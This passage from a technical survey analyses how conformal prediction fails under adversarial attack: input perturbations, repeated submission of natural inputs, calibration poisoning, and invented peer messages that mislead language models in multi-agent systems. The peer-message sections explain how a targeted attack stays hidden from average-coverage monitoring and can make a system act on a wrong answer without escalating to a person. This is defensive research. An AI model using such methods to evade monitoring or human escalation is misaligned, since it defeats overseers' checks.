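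The other harm, a useless set, occurs when the defender recalibrates on attacked data. If the calibration photographs in the road-sign example had been attacked in the same way, the threshold might have risen from 0.80 to 0.97. The set would then include every label with a probability of at least 0.03, which would restore coverage but put all four labels in the set.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked the calibration and test images with the same method, which keeps the two exchangeable. With networks trained in the ordinary way, three conformal methods kept their coverage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the prediction sets contained nearly all the labels. On clean images, the sets averaged 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues say they used the same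 set-up as Gendler and colleagues, but Gendler and colleagues calibrated on clean images. This difference explains why Gendler's sets often missed the true label, while Liu's covered it but were too large to be useful.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, reduced the problem. Liu and colleagues tested such networks with AutoAttack, a standard and strong combination of attacks. The prediction sets averaged 2.5 of the 10 labels on CIFAR-10 and 14.3 of the 100 labels on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a more elaborate form of adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 24.9% to 27.4%, but the average set grew from 14.3 to 15.3 labels. This can happen because accuracy depends only on how often the true label ranks first, while set size also depends on how low it ranks in the other cases.

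### Which perturbations to defend against

The studies allow very different amounts of change. Liu and colleagues mostly let the attacker alter each value by at most 8/255. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by that much moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, 14 times the radius Gendler and colleagues used. Carlevaro and colleagues tested an ordinary conformal predictor against PGD with a radius of only 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

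| Study | Farthest Euclidean move of a CIFAR-10 image | Calibration images | Result for an ordinarily trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlevaro and colleagues | 0.03 | clean | 89% coverage |
| Gendler and colleagues | 0.125 | clean | 27% coverage |
| Liu and colleagues, method of Gendler and colleagues | 0.5 | attacked | coverage kept, nearly all 10 labels |
| Liu and colleagues, APS score | 1.74 | attacked | coverage kept, nearly all 10 labels |

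The networks differ too, so the table does not isolate the effect of distance, but it may still explain why two papers disagree about Euclidean attacks. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* omits these attacks from its experiments on the grounds that ordinary networks remain accurate under them "at comparable budgets", while Gendler and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed. If a comparable budget means the same number, the Euclidean radius would be 8/255, or about 0.03, and Carlevaro and colleagues also found little damage at that size.

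Carlevaro and colleagues question whether defenders should protect the whole ball. In the threat model they call realistic, the attacker wants any wrong answer from the classifier, knows its architecture and parameters, and uses only attacks from a known list, such as PGD and FGSM. They argue that verifying every point in the ball takes too much computation for large networks. They also argue that it covers points no practical attack can find, which makes the resulting security claims unfalsifiable. The second argument is weaker than the first, since a single uncovered input can help to refute a guarantee for the whole ball, although it is hard to test whether the protection against hard-to-find points was needed.

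The defence proposed by Carlevaro and colleagues runs every listed attack on each calibration example, keeps the version that gives the true label the lowest probability, and computes the threshold from the scores of those versions. The prediction sets then cover new examples at the nominal level if those examples undergo the same treatment, and weaker attacks from the list do less harm. The guarantee does not cover a newly discovered attack until the defender adds it to the list and recalibrates, a limitation that Carlevaro and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee can also fail against a stronger version of a listed attack. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* found that when the strength of the calibration attacks was fixed, coverage declined as the test attack grew stronger.

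The argument also holds only if the true label's score rises whenever its probability falls. The APS score does not always do this, although Carlevaro and colleagues claim that it does. In the road-sign example, "stop" has a probability of 0.30, ranks second behind "yield" and has an APS score of 0.85. Suppose that an attack lowers "stop" to 0.28 and changes the other probabilities to 0.27, 0.24 and 0.21. "Stop" now ranks first, so its APS score drops to 0.28 and it is more likely to enter the set.

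The size of the sets depends heavily on the network. Carlevaro and colleagues tested several networks on ImageNet, with changes of at most 4/255 per value and calibration against the strongest listed attack. An ordinary ResNet-50 returned all 1,000 labels for every image, while the most robust network returned 8.4 on average. The ordinary network returned 39 labels when calibrated against DeepFool alone, a less effective attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, and all 1,000 when calibrated against PGD alone. A defender with a short list can therefore get small sets because the list omits the attacks that would have enlarged them.

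### When the attacker controls only some features

A ball treats every input value alike, but in network security an attacker controls the traffic it sends and not the replies of the machine it contacts. Li's threat model therefore lets the attacker alter features on its own side of the connection, such as packet and byte counts. The test procedure then updates dependent features, such as rates.

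Li fine-tuned the language model LLaMA3-8B to read descriptions of network connections and assign one of five labels. The nominal coverage was 95%, with 300 clean connections for calibration and 300 for testing, and Li repeated the experiment with three random samples. Li replaced the value of each controllable feature with a random one within 0.15 or 0.30 of the original, in normalised units, without searching for harmful changes.

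| Benchmark | Coverage, changes up to 0.15 | Coverage, changes up to 0.30 | True label ranked first, changes up to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 36.1% | 32.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 8.0% | 14.8% |

Recalibrating on traffic with the same random changes brought coverage back to about 95% on all three benchmarks. On HIKARI-2021 the sets stayed close to one label. On CIC-IDS-2018 they contained an average of at least 4.2 of the five labels, because recalibration raises the threshold but cannot restore the order of the labels.

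Searching for harmful changes lowered coverage much further. On RT-IoT2022, Li tried 20 random changes per connection and kept the one that scored as least compatible with the true label. Coverage fell to between 0% and 0.6% for three language models that were all at least 99% accurate on clean data. The attacker needs the model's scores and the true label, but not the model's parameters. Someone who launches an attack on a network would usually know the true label.

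Li then fine-tuned the models on only the features that the attacker's changes did not affect. In all 180 attack attempts, the model's input was identical to the clean one, so the prediction sets did not change. Clean accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. If the attacker cannot influence the remaining features, G is zero for every input and the ordinary guarantee applies, whatever the attacker knows. That is doubtful here, because one of the five remaining features is the duration of the connection, which a sender can extend by waiting, and Li lists durations among the features that attackers control. The result also comes from a single benchmark in a single-author preprint.

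### The assumption that the label does not change

Coverage under attack is the probability that the prediction set for the altered input contains the original input's label. This definition makes sense only if the alteration leaves the true label unchanged. A photograph altered by a distance of 0.125 clearly keeps its label, but a larger change can give the input a different true label, and coverage is then measured against the wrong one.

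Suppose an attack perturbs 100 inputs and 60 of their prediction sets contain the original label, so measured coverage is 60%. If the attack changed the true label of 10 of the other 40 inputs, and their sets contain the new label, true coverage is 70%. If those 10 inputs are instead among the 60, and their sets contain only the original label, true coverage is 50%.

In the intrusion data, an alteration can easily change the true label. A denial-of-service attack floods a machine with traffic, and the flood depends partly on the attacker's packet count. If the alteration reduces that count far enough, the connection may no longer be an attack, but the experiment still expects the label "denial of service". Li assumes that labels stay the same and does not claim that every altered set of features corresponds to traffic that somebody could send. Where no such traffic exists, there is no true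 label to cover. The low coverage figures show that the scores are fragile, but they may overstate how often a working attack would escape the detector.

A ball of small radius also excludes some harmless changes. Brightening every value of a CIFAR image by 0.1 leaves its content unchanged for a human viewer, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5.5, which is 44 times the radius in the experiment of Gendler and colleagues. Rotations and stickers fall far outside such a ball too. A guarantee for the ball does not cover an attacker who can use these changes, even though the inputs keep their true label.

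## Choosing which inputs to submit and changing the context around them

An attacker can defeat a conformal predictor without altering the input. At a nominal coverage level of 90%, the prediction set omits the correct answer for about one natural input in ten, and the attacker can search for one of these to submit. If the model also reads other text before it answers, such as messages from other models, the attacker can write that text and leave the question unchanged.

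### Submitting genuine inputs until one fails

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) calls the simplest version the test set attack. The attacker submits unmodified inputs and hopes for an error. Any classifier that makes mistakes on its test set is open to this, and the attacker needs no technical skill. The paper includes cases from Twitter of people fooling a phone app that recognises hot dogs, some with plain photographs of a granola bar or a traffic cone.

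Suppose a conformal predictor covers exactly 90% of inputs and the attacker submits independent draws. The probability that k prediction sets all contain the true label is 0.9ᵏ, so the probability that at least one of 22 sets omits it (a miss) is 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90.2%. Seven draws give a better than even chance of a miss. If the predictor misses a share m of inputs, the attacker needs ln(0.1)/ln(1 − m) draws, rounded up, for a 90% chance of a miss.

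| Share of inputs that the predictor misses | Tries for a 90% chance of at least one miss |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 11 |
| 50% | 4 |

All the tries are compared with the same threshold, so they are not quite independent. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the exact distribution of the number of covered inputs in a batch that shares one calibration set. It is a beta-binomial distribution, obtained by drawing the predictor's coverage from the Beta distribution described earlier and then covering each input independently with that probability. The dependence hardly matters to an attacker. With 999 calibration examples, 22 tries produce at least one miss with probability 89.9%, and with 99 examples the probability is 87.7%.

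A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes, so the test set attack takes longer. Conformal calibration removes this advantage. Ties aside, the theorem's upper bound keeps average coverage close to 90% however accurate the model is, so a better model produces smaller prediction sets but misses just as often. Only a higher nominal level makes misses rarer. Going from 90% to 99% raises the number of tries the attacker needs from 22 to 230, and a script can make 230 tries quickly if nobody limits the attempts.

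The attack doesn't contradict the theorem. If the attacker submits all 22 inputs to the deployed system, coverage on them is still 90% on average, but one miss may be all the attacker wanted. If the attacker first tries the inputs on a private copy and submits only the failures, coverage on the submitted inputs is zero.

To recognise a failure, the attacker must know the true label and be able to tell whether the prediction set contains it. The attacker usually knows the label, since somebody who photographs a stop sign knows what it is. They can check the set directly or infer whether it contains the label from what the system does next, for example when a filter lets a forbidden picture through. If the model and the threshold stay fixed, an input that caused a failure once will cause it again, so the attacker can reuse it. A defender can make the search harder by limiting attempts. Gilmer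 and colleagues suggest that a social media site might ban a user at the first attempt to upload a prohibited image, which would leave the attacker with one try per account.

### Picking inputs that are likely to fail

An attacker who can recognise hard inputs needs fewer tries. In the earlier example, the predictor missed half of the night photographs, so submitting four of them gives a 94% chance of at least one miss. No useful method can guarantee coverage at every input, so there may always be a group like this for an attacker to find.

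Some procedures make coverage more uneven between groups. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) added a penalty for low-ranked labels to the APS score, which shortens the longest sets. With a large penalty, the method covers hard images too rarely and gives larger sets to easy ones, so average coverage stays at the nominal level.

Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, measured coverage on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because people can classify them and a ResNet-50 network gets them wrong. With the probability score and a threshold calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, coverage was 2.9% for ResNet-50. It was 48.6% for ViT-B, the most accurate of the six networks tested, even though the photographs were chosen for a different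 network's mistakes. ViT-B's prediction sets contained 1.2 labels on average, so its predictions would have looked confident. Kasa and Taylor treat ImageNet-A as a shifted distribution, so selecting for mistakes may not explain the whole loss of coverage. The results still suggest that an attacker can do much of the search for such inputs on their own model.

An attacker can also easily lower coverage by submitting inputs from rare categories. On PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which most species have few images, Kasa and Taylor's ResNet-152 reached 89.9% coverage over all test images but only 50.5% when averaged over species. Somebody who picked a species at random and then a photograph of it would find the true label missing about half the time. Calibrating each species separately raised the species average to 67.6%, but the sets grew from 1.5 to 12.7 labels.

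Statisticians run into the same problem when they select cases for honest reasons. A researcher may want prediction sets only for the most promising drug candidates, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that coverage on such a selection can be far below the nominal level. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) fixes this by calibrating on a reference set of the calibration examples that the same rule would have selected had they been the test case. These examples remain exchangeable with the selected test case.

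The repair works only if the defender knows how the attacker selects inputs. If an attacker submits only night photographs, the defender can calibrate on night photographs. But if an attacker submits whatever the predictor currently misses, the selection depends on the threshold. Each recalibration changes which inputs the predictor misses, and the attacker can search again.

### Peers who agree on a wrong answer

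Hu and Su study an attacker who controls what a language model reads alongside the question. In some systems, several models exchange answers before one of them, or a combination of them, decides. Hu and Su calibrated on questions alone, then added six invented peers who agreed on a wrong answer in lines such as "Mary: I think this answer is (B)".

In their main experiments, Hu and Su used the probability score with four open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA). They randomly split the data into equal calibration and test halves 2,000 times, keeping the proportions of models and datasets fixed, and averaged the results. They also generated new peer messages in each of three runs.

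| What the model sees (nominal level 90%) | Coverage in the three runs |
|---|---|
| the question alone | 90.0% to 90.1% |
| peers who agree on a wrong answer | 73.5% to 74.2% |
| the same, one peer with a title such as "lab supervisor" | 74.0% to 75.1% |
| peers who disagree with one another | 94.0% to 94.4% |
| peers who agree on the correct answer | 93.5% to 94.5% |

At a nominal level of 95%, coverage fell to 86.4% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. At 99%, coverage did not fall, but only because the sets contained nearly every option. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, coverage at the 90% level fell further, to 69.8%.

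Hu and Su assume that the attacker controls the software that passes messages between the models, or has compromised one model in the group. The experiments fit the first case better, because one compromised model among honest ones would usually produce disagreement, and coverage rose when the peers disagreed. Hu and Su leave the effect of the number of wrong peers and an attack on a complete deployed system to future work.

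### Counting the items that cross the threshold

Write S₀ for the score of the correct answer when the model answers alone, S₁ for its score after the peers have spoken, and q for the threshold. Hu and Su show that the loss of coverage equals

P(S₀ ≤ q < S₁) − P(S₁ ≤ q < S₀)

The first term is the share of items whose correct answer leaves the prediction set, and the second is the share whose correct answer enters it. Items whose correct answer stays inside or outside the set cancel out. Li's formula for the best possible attack has only the first term, because an optimal attacker never raises the probability of the correct answer. Inventing peers is a cruder attack that sometimes raises that probability.

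In the first run, 19.8% of items went from covered to uncovered and 3.2% went the other way, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points, from 90.1% to 73.5%. The items that became covered were mostly questions the model had been confidently wrong about. When the peers argued for a different wrong answer, the model moved probability away from its own wrong answer, and some of that probability went to the correct option.

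The peers affected the models very differently. Answering alone, Gemma and Qwen-7B gave the correct answer nearly the same average probability, about 0.75. After the peers had spoken, that probability fell by 0.15 for Gemma and by 0.75 for Qwen. With a separate threshold for each model, Gemma's coverage stayed at 90% and Qwen's fell to 61%. Neither confidence nor accuracy without peers predicted how a model would respond to them, so Hu and Su recommend a stress test before deployment. The operator shows each candidate model unanimous wrong peers and counts how often it changes its answer. Across six models, those that changed their answers more often tended to have lower coverage under pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.89 on the two main datasets and −0.71 on the broader set. Hu and Su propose no cutoff below which a model is safe.

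The models in these experiments are small by current standards, but even the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, had only 63.0% coverage under pressure with its own threshold. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) provides indirect evidence on bigger systems, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Irrelevant documents, unrelated chat history or misleading passages in the context reduced average accuracy by about 9% to nearly 80%, depending on the model. However, the study measured accuracy rather than coverage, and much of the added text was random rather than chosen by an attacker.

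### The least certain questions

Hu and Su then averaged the four models' probabilities and treated the result as one predictor. Under pressure its coverage fell from 90.1% to 75.7%, and the loss was very uneven. They sorted the questions by the probability that the predictor gave to the correct answer without peers:

| Position in that order, from least to most confident | Coverage without peers | Coverage with unanimous wrong peers |
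|---|---|---|
| lowest 10% | 13.4% | 23.6% |
| 10% to 20% | 87.3% | 47.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 100% | 70.7% |
| 40% to 70% | 100% | 84.3% |
| 70% to 100% | 100% | 97.3% |

The predictor misses most of the lowest tenth even without an attack, so an attacker has little to gain there. The next tenth, which Hu and Su call the targeted band, lies just above the threshold, so a modest attack is enough to remove the correct answer from the set. Coverage in this band was close to 90% without peers, so the attack caused the later fall to 47%.

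An attacker would need to know the correct answers to find the band exactly, so Hu and Su tested three attackers who choose 10% of the questions without knowing them. The first queries the system beforehand and picks the questions on which it is least confident. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%. The second sees only the prediction sets and picks the questions with the largest ones, where coverage fell by 37.9 points. The third never queries the system and ranks the questions with its own model, Qwen2.5-32B. Coverage on the questions it chose fell by 36.4 points. On a random tenth of the questions, coverage fell by 14.3 points.

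The size of these losses is uncertain. For the attacker who probes the system, an appendix to the paper lists a drop from 79.3% to 53.5%, or 26 points, while the main text has a drop of 40, and Hu and Su don't explain the difference. An attacker can choose the questions without an answer key, but the peers still have to assert a wrong answer. An attacker who picked one of four options at random would support the correct one a quarter of the time, which raises coverage. An attacker with a good model of their own could pick wrong answers more reliably.

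The samples are also small. The first run has 1,200 question-model pairs, so the four-model predictor has only 300 questions, and half of them are used for calibration. This leaves about 15 questions in the band in each split. The band's coverage under pressure had a standard deviation of 21 points across the 2,000 splits, which all reuse the same 300 questions.

### Why average coverage hides the attack

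An operator who monitors a conformal predictor normally compares average coverage with the nominal level. If an attacker targets a tenth of the questions and coverage on them falls by 40 points, the average falls by 4 points. Hu and Su found that average coverage fell from 90.1% to 86.0%. An attacker who targeted only 2% of the questions would move the average by less than one point.

Drops of that size can be hard to distinguish from random variation. By Marques F.'s formula, with 150 calibration and 150 test questions, average coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points when nobody attacks, so a 4-point drop could easily occur by chance. With 999 calibration examples and 1,000 labelled test cases, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, and an operator would probably notice a 4-point drop but not a 1-point drop. To measure coverage on live questions, the operator also needs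 the correct answers, which may arrive late or never. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking an implementation by comparing its average coverage over repeated trials with a simulation of what the theory predicts. That check finds programming errors, but it uses clean data, so a system under this attack would pass it.

The 75.7% figure, for an attack on every question, should not reassure whoever monitors it, though Hu and Su also describe it as reassuring. An operator who had promised 90% coverage would have reason to investigate a 14-point shortfall. Average coverage does conceal the attack on a chosen tenth of the questions.

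### When the system acts on a single answer

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which three language models debate a question over four rounds and state a probability for each option. The system averages the probabilities and forms a conformal set at a nominal coverage level of 95%. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it passes the question to a person. In 586 cases, the debate ended with all three models agreeing on a wrong answer. In 81.9% of these, the set did not contain exactly one answer, so the question would have gone to a person.

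Hu and Su rebuilt this rule with their four models at the 90% level. In 12.1% of the questions where the peers had turned the predictor's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without asking anyone. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, the figure was 71.4%.

Hu and Su present this as a defeat of the published defence, but their experiment does not establish that, because they calibrated on answers the models gave alone. Wang and colleagues calibrate a separate threshold for each round of the debate, on answers the models gave after reading one another's arguments, so their calibration scores already reflect ordinary peer influence. An attacker who replaces the debaters' messages with invented ones would still break exchangeability in the original system, because its calibration debates contained no invented messages. Nobody has measured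 how much coverage the system would lose.

### Repairs and what they cost

Weighted conformal prediction, the standard remedy for a change in the inputs, weights each calibration example by the ratio of its probability under the test distribution to its probability under the calibration distribution. Hu and Su define the input as the question. Because the questions have the same distribution at calibration and test, every weight is 1 and the method returns the ordinary threshold, which leaves coverage at about 74%.

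Coverage still falls under pressure when each model has its own threshold. Llama had seemed immune, with 99.3% coverage, because the shared threshold admitted any option with a probability of at least 0.0004. That threshold was so low because the other three models often gave the correct answer a probability near zero. Llama's own threshold requires 0.0126, which lowered its coverage to about 72%. Qwen's coverage rose from 34% to 61%, and Mistral's reached about 74%. At the 95% level, separate thresholds brought Qwen to about 90% and Mistral to about 88%, so much of the loss at that level came from pooling the scores of dissimilar models.

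| Change to the four-model predictor | Effect under pressure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| nominal level of 95% | the system acts on a wrong answer in 1.9% of flipped questions, down from 12.1%; the targeted band is 21 points below its target, down from 43 | sets grow from 2.4 to 3.3 of the 4 options |
| calibration on answers given under pressure | coverage returns to 90.0%, and to 83.9% on the targeted band | sets grow from 2.4 to 3.1 options |
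| APS score | coverage on the band changes by −3 to +6 points | sets average 4.0 of the 4 options |

The APS result does not show that APS is a defence, because its sets included nearly every option, leaving little that could drop out. The sets were this large because, on more than a tenth of the calibration questions, the correct answer ranked so low that its cumulative score was almost 1, which raised the threshold to 0.9997. Hu and Su acknowledge that their findings are therefore about the probability score, and that a system using APS would act alone on only 4.5% of questions even without an attacker.

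Calibrating on pressured answers is the only repair that restores average coverage at the 90% level. It restores exchangeability, as calibrating against an attack known in advance does. Hu and Su stress that the system then acts alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% for clean calibration without peers. A fairer comparison is with the clean threshold under pressure, which let the system act alone on 9.2% of questions, so recalibration reduces autonomy there by less than 6 percentage points.

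They also object that the defender would have to know in advance which questions the attacker will target. The defender could avoid this by applying the looser threshold to every question, but the sets would then be larger than necessary when nobody attacks. The defender's synthetic peer messages would also have to resemble the attacker's, which is a harder problem. An attacker who writes more persuasive messages could raise the scores beyond anything in the calibration data. Hu and Su suggest testing calibration on a mixture of synthetic peer messages but report no results.

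### Whether the transcript is part of the input

Hu and Su describe the failure as a score-mechanism shift, meaning that the distribution of scores for a given question changes while the distribution of questions does not. This description treats the question alone as the input, without the peers' messages. A language model receives the question and the messages as one text, and its weights do not change. If the whole text is the input, the inputs change but the score function does not, and the attack is a perturbation of the test input in which the attacker may add any text.

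The change of description makes weighted conformal prediction applicable in principle, but it still doesn't work. The weights require the ratio between a text's probability under attack and its probability at calibration. Calibration on questions alone contains no texts with peer messages, so their calibration probability is zero and the ratio is undefined. Hu and Su also argue that the method would fail even if the calibration data did contain such messages. The attacker chooses the messages and can change them after seeing any estimate the defender forms, so there is no fixed test distribution from which to compute a ratio.

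The choice of input affects what the operator calibrates. The conference version of *From Debate to Decision* starts from the premise that operators should calibrate the output of the whole pipeline, not the outputs of individual models. This accounts for the ordinary effect of models reading one another, which calibration on questions alone leaves out. But the guarantee then covers only conversations like those in the calibration data, and an attacker who can write the messages can produce a different kind.

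## Poisoning the calibration data

An attacker who alters calibration examples moves the threshold, which affects every prediction set until somebody recalibrates. Scholten and Günnemann mention that an attacker could tamper with the data during labelling.

### How altered scores move the threshold

The road-sign classifier has 999 calibration photographs, and with α = 0.1 its threshold is the 900th smallest score. An attacker who wants to lower coverage has to lower this threshold. Suppose they replace the 50 highest scores with very low ones. The new scores go to the bottom of the sorted list and push all the others up by 50 places, so the score now in 900th place is the one that had rank 850 among the clean scores. A clean new example's true label scores at or below that value with probability 850/1,000. Average coverage drops from 90% to 85%. For j replaced scores:

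threshold = clean score of rank 900 − j

average coverage = (900 − j)/1,000

The replacement scores only have to fall below the new threshold, so flipping a label is often enough. A calibration photograph like the stop sign with the branch scores 0.70 under its true label, but 0.45 if the attacker relabels it "yield", the model's top prediction. This makes the calibration data look easier than real data, the reverse of what an attacker does to a test input. If the 850th clean score was 0.68, the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.68, and the prediction set {yield, stop} for the new photograph loses "stop".

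The opposite attack makes the prediction sets larger. If the attacker replaces any 100 scores with very high ones, only 899 genuine scores remain, so the score in 900th place is one of the attacker's, and the attacker controls the threshold. If scores have no upper limit, the attacker can set the threshold so high that every prediction set contains every label. The score 1 − p(y | x) cannot exceed 1, but an attacker can get close to 1 by giving photographs labels to which the model assigns a probability near 0. A threshold of 0.9999 admits every label with a probability of at least 0.0001.

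The effect of 50 examples depends on what the attacker can do with them. Adding or deleting examples changes n, and therefore the threshold's rank.

| What the attacker does | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| replaces the 50 highest scores with very low ones | 85.0% |
| deletes the 50 highest scores | 85.5% |
| replaces 50 randomly chosen scores with very low ones | 89.5% |
| adds 50 very low scores | 89.5% |
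| adds 50 very high scores | 94.5% |
| replaces the 50 lowest scores with very high ones | 95.0% |

Nearly all the loss of coverage comes from removing hard examples. An attacker who can only add data can hardly lower coverage, because each added example also raises the threshold's rank by 0.9. They can still make the prediction sets larger, and 111 added examples with very high scores are enough to determine the threshold.

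A small attack is hard to notice. Replacing ten scores lowers coverage by one percentage point, which is about the standard deviation of coverage across clean calibration sets of this size.

### Taking a higher rank

A defender who assumes that at most j of the 999 scores are false can use the received score of rank 900 + j as the threshold. At least 900 + j scores lie at or below it, and at most j of those are false, so at least 900 are genuine. The clean 900th score is therefore at or below the new threshold, and coverage is at least 90% whatever the attacker did. With j = 50, the threshold is the 950th score. Without an attack, coverage is then 95%, and the sets are as large as those of an ordinary predictor with a 95% nominal level.

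This defence makes the inflating attack easier. An attacker who replaces 50 scores with very high ones leaves 949 genuine scores, so the 950th score is the attacker's. Without the defence, the same attack takes 100 replacements. A defender who wants to guarantee both 90% coverage and a threshold no higher than the largest genuine score can therefore tolerate at most 49 false scores, just under α/2 of the calibration set.

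The highest rank available is 999, so the rule can protect coverage against at most 99 false scores. With 100, it would need the 1,000th of 999 scores, so the threshold would have to be infinite. No other way of computing the threshold can tolerate many more false scores. Suppose that for 11% of the population the true label has an enormous score, H. About 110 of the 999 clean calibration examples have that score, and an attacker who may replace 150 examples can almost always replace all of these with ordinary ones, leaving no trace of H in the defender's data. Whatever finite threshold the defender computes from these data, H could be higher, and the predictor would miss 11% of new inputs. In a larger calibration set, the share of examples with score H varies less, so the attacker's budget can be closer to a fraction α of the examples, though it must still exceed it.

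These calculations assume that j is known. In *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2024) study a setting where it often isn't, in which several parties, such as hospitals, calibrate together without pooling their data, and some may be malicious. They prove a bound on coverage that approaches the desired level asymptotically, and they propose a way to estimate the number of malicious parties when the defender doesn't know it.

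### Searching for the most cautious threshold

The rank rule allows for false scores of any value. An attacker who can make only small changes to photographs has less power, and Zargarbashi and colleagues use this limit to get a lower threshold and therefore smaller prediction sets. Their attacker can change the features of at most k examples, each within its own ball, but not the labels.

The defender doesn't know which examples are false. But if an altered photograph lies within distance r of the original, the original also lies within distance r of the altered one. The defender can therefore consider every calibration set that might have been the clean one, and take the highest threshold that any of them gives. With x̃ᵢ for the received inputs, the problem is:

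maximise the threshold computed from s(z₁, y₁), …, s(zₙ, yₙ)

subject to zᵢ ∈ B(x̃ᵢ) for every i, and zᵢ ≠ x̃ᵢ for at most k of them

The clean set is one of the candidates, so the maximum is at least as high as the clean threshold. The new prediction set therefore includes every label that the clean predictor would include, so coverage of clean test inputs is at least 1 − α.

Searching all the images in a ball is impossible, so Zargarbashi and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on the score each calibration example could have within its ball. They obtain these bounds by randomised smoothing, which replaces an input's score with its average over many noisy copies of the input. This works because the average can change only slowly as the input moves. Searching over scores between the bounds then gives a threshold that can be higher than necessary but never too low.

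A limit on how far the attacker can lower each score can give a lower threshold than the rank rule. Suppose the nine received scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90, with α = 0.2. The ordinary threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60. If the attacker could have altered one example and lowered its score by at most 0.15, the worst case is that the score of 0.60 was really 0.75, so the cautious threshold is 0.75. The rank rule allows for a change of any size, so it uses the ninth score, 0.90. If the attacker could have altered all nine examples by this much, the cautious threshold would still be 0.75, but the rank rule has no finite threshold for more than one false score.

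For flipped labels, the defender considers every way of changing at most k labels back. The features are clean, so the defender can read off the model's score for each possible label and needs no smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues write both searches as mixed-integer linear programs, in which yes-or-no variables record which examples changed and which scores lie below the threshold. Standard software solves these programs in a few minutes for calibration sets of the size they use. For altered features, a simpler method also works. A threshold t is possible if enough examples score at least t, counting up to k that score lower but could reach t, and the defender can check this by sorting.

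They tested label flips on CIFAR-10 with the APS score, averaging over 100 random calibration sets. They used small sets of 100 to 150 examples because they consider large ones unrealistic.

| Labels the attacker may flip | Coverage, ordinary threshold, poisoned | Coverage, cautious threshold, poisoned | Average set, cautious threshold, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.7% | 89.7% | 1.41 labels |
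| 1 | 87.2% | 90.0% | 1.58 labels |
| 2 | 85.9% | 90.1% | 1.62 labels |

Flipping one label reduced coverage by 2.5 percentage points, more than the change in the threshold's rank can explain. One flip moves the threshold by one rank, which lowers coverage by at most about one point with 100 examples. A second flip reduced coverage by a further 1.3 points, which is closer to that limit. The optimisation may round the threshold's rank differently from the ordinary procedure, which would add a one-off loss at the first flip. Protecting against one or two flips adds only about 0.2 labels per prediction set.

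For altered features, the attacker used PGD on the calibration images and then solved the same kind of program, with the opposite aim, to choose which images to replace. With a small budget, an ordinary predictor's coverage fell only slightly. It fell substantially when the attacker could alter every image. The cautious threshold kept its coverage even then, at a cost that depended on both k and the radius:

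| Radius of the ball | Examples the attacker may alter | Average set (of 10 labels) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3 | 1.84 | 94.6% |
| 0.12 | all | 3.17 | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.76 | 94.0% |
| 0.25 | all | 7.32 | 99.6% |

With three altered examples, the radius makes almost no difference, because three examples can move the threshold by at most three ranks, however far each one moves. With all examples at risk, only the radius limits the attacker. Part of the increase in set size in that case comes from the smoothing, because Zargarbashi and colleagues estimate each average from 10,000 noisy copies and add a margin for the estimation error. Without this margin, the set sizes in the two rows with all examples at risk would be 2.47 and 4.48, but the guarantee would hold only approximately.

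The cautious threshold protects only coverage. Zargarbashi and colleagues list this as a limitation, since an attacker may prefer to inflate the prediction sets, and always taking the highest plausible threshold helps such an attacker. The threshold also assumes clean test inputs. Their separate certificate for evasion can be added to guard against perturbed inputs, but it makes the sets even larger.

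### Random errors and deliberate ones

Calibration data contain mistakes even without an attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Einbinder and colleagues, which found that ordinary conformal prediction withstands random label noise, such as annotators' slips. The rank arithmetic shows when this is true.

Suppose that a random fraction ε of the calibration examples is false, with no connection between an example's score and its chance of being false. Let F(q) be the probability that a genuine example scores at or below the threshold q, and G(q) the same probability for a false one. F(q) is also the coverage on clean test data. With a large calibration set, 90% of the received scores lie at or below q:

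(1 − ε) · F(q) + ε · G(q) = 0.9

and therefore

F(q) = (0.9 − ε · G(q)) / (1 − ε)

Coverage is at least 90% exactly when G(q) is at most 0.9, meaning that at most 90% of the false examples score at or below the threshold. With a decent model, random label errors easily meet this condition. An annotator who clicks a random wrong label usually picks one the model considers unlikely, so the false example gets a high score. If only 5% of the wrong labels score below the threshold, 5% noise gives coverage of 94.5%, so the guarantee holds, though the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

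Heavier noise enlarges the sets further. If 30% of the calibration labels are random wrong labels, and the model separates right from wrong labels well, the threshold has to rise until about two thirds of the wrong labels score below it. The sets then contain the true label and about two thirds of the others.

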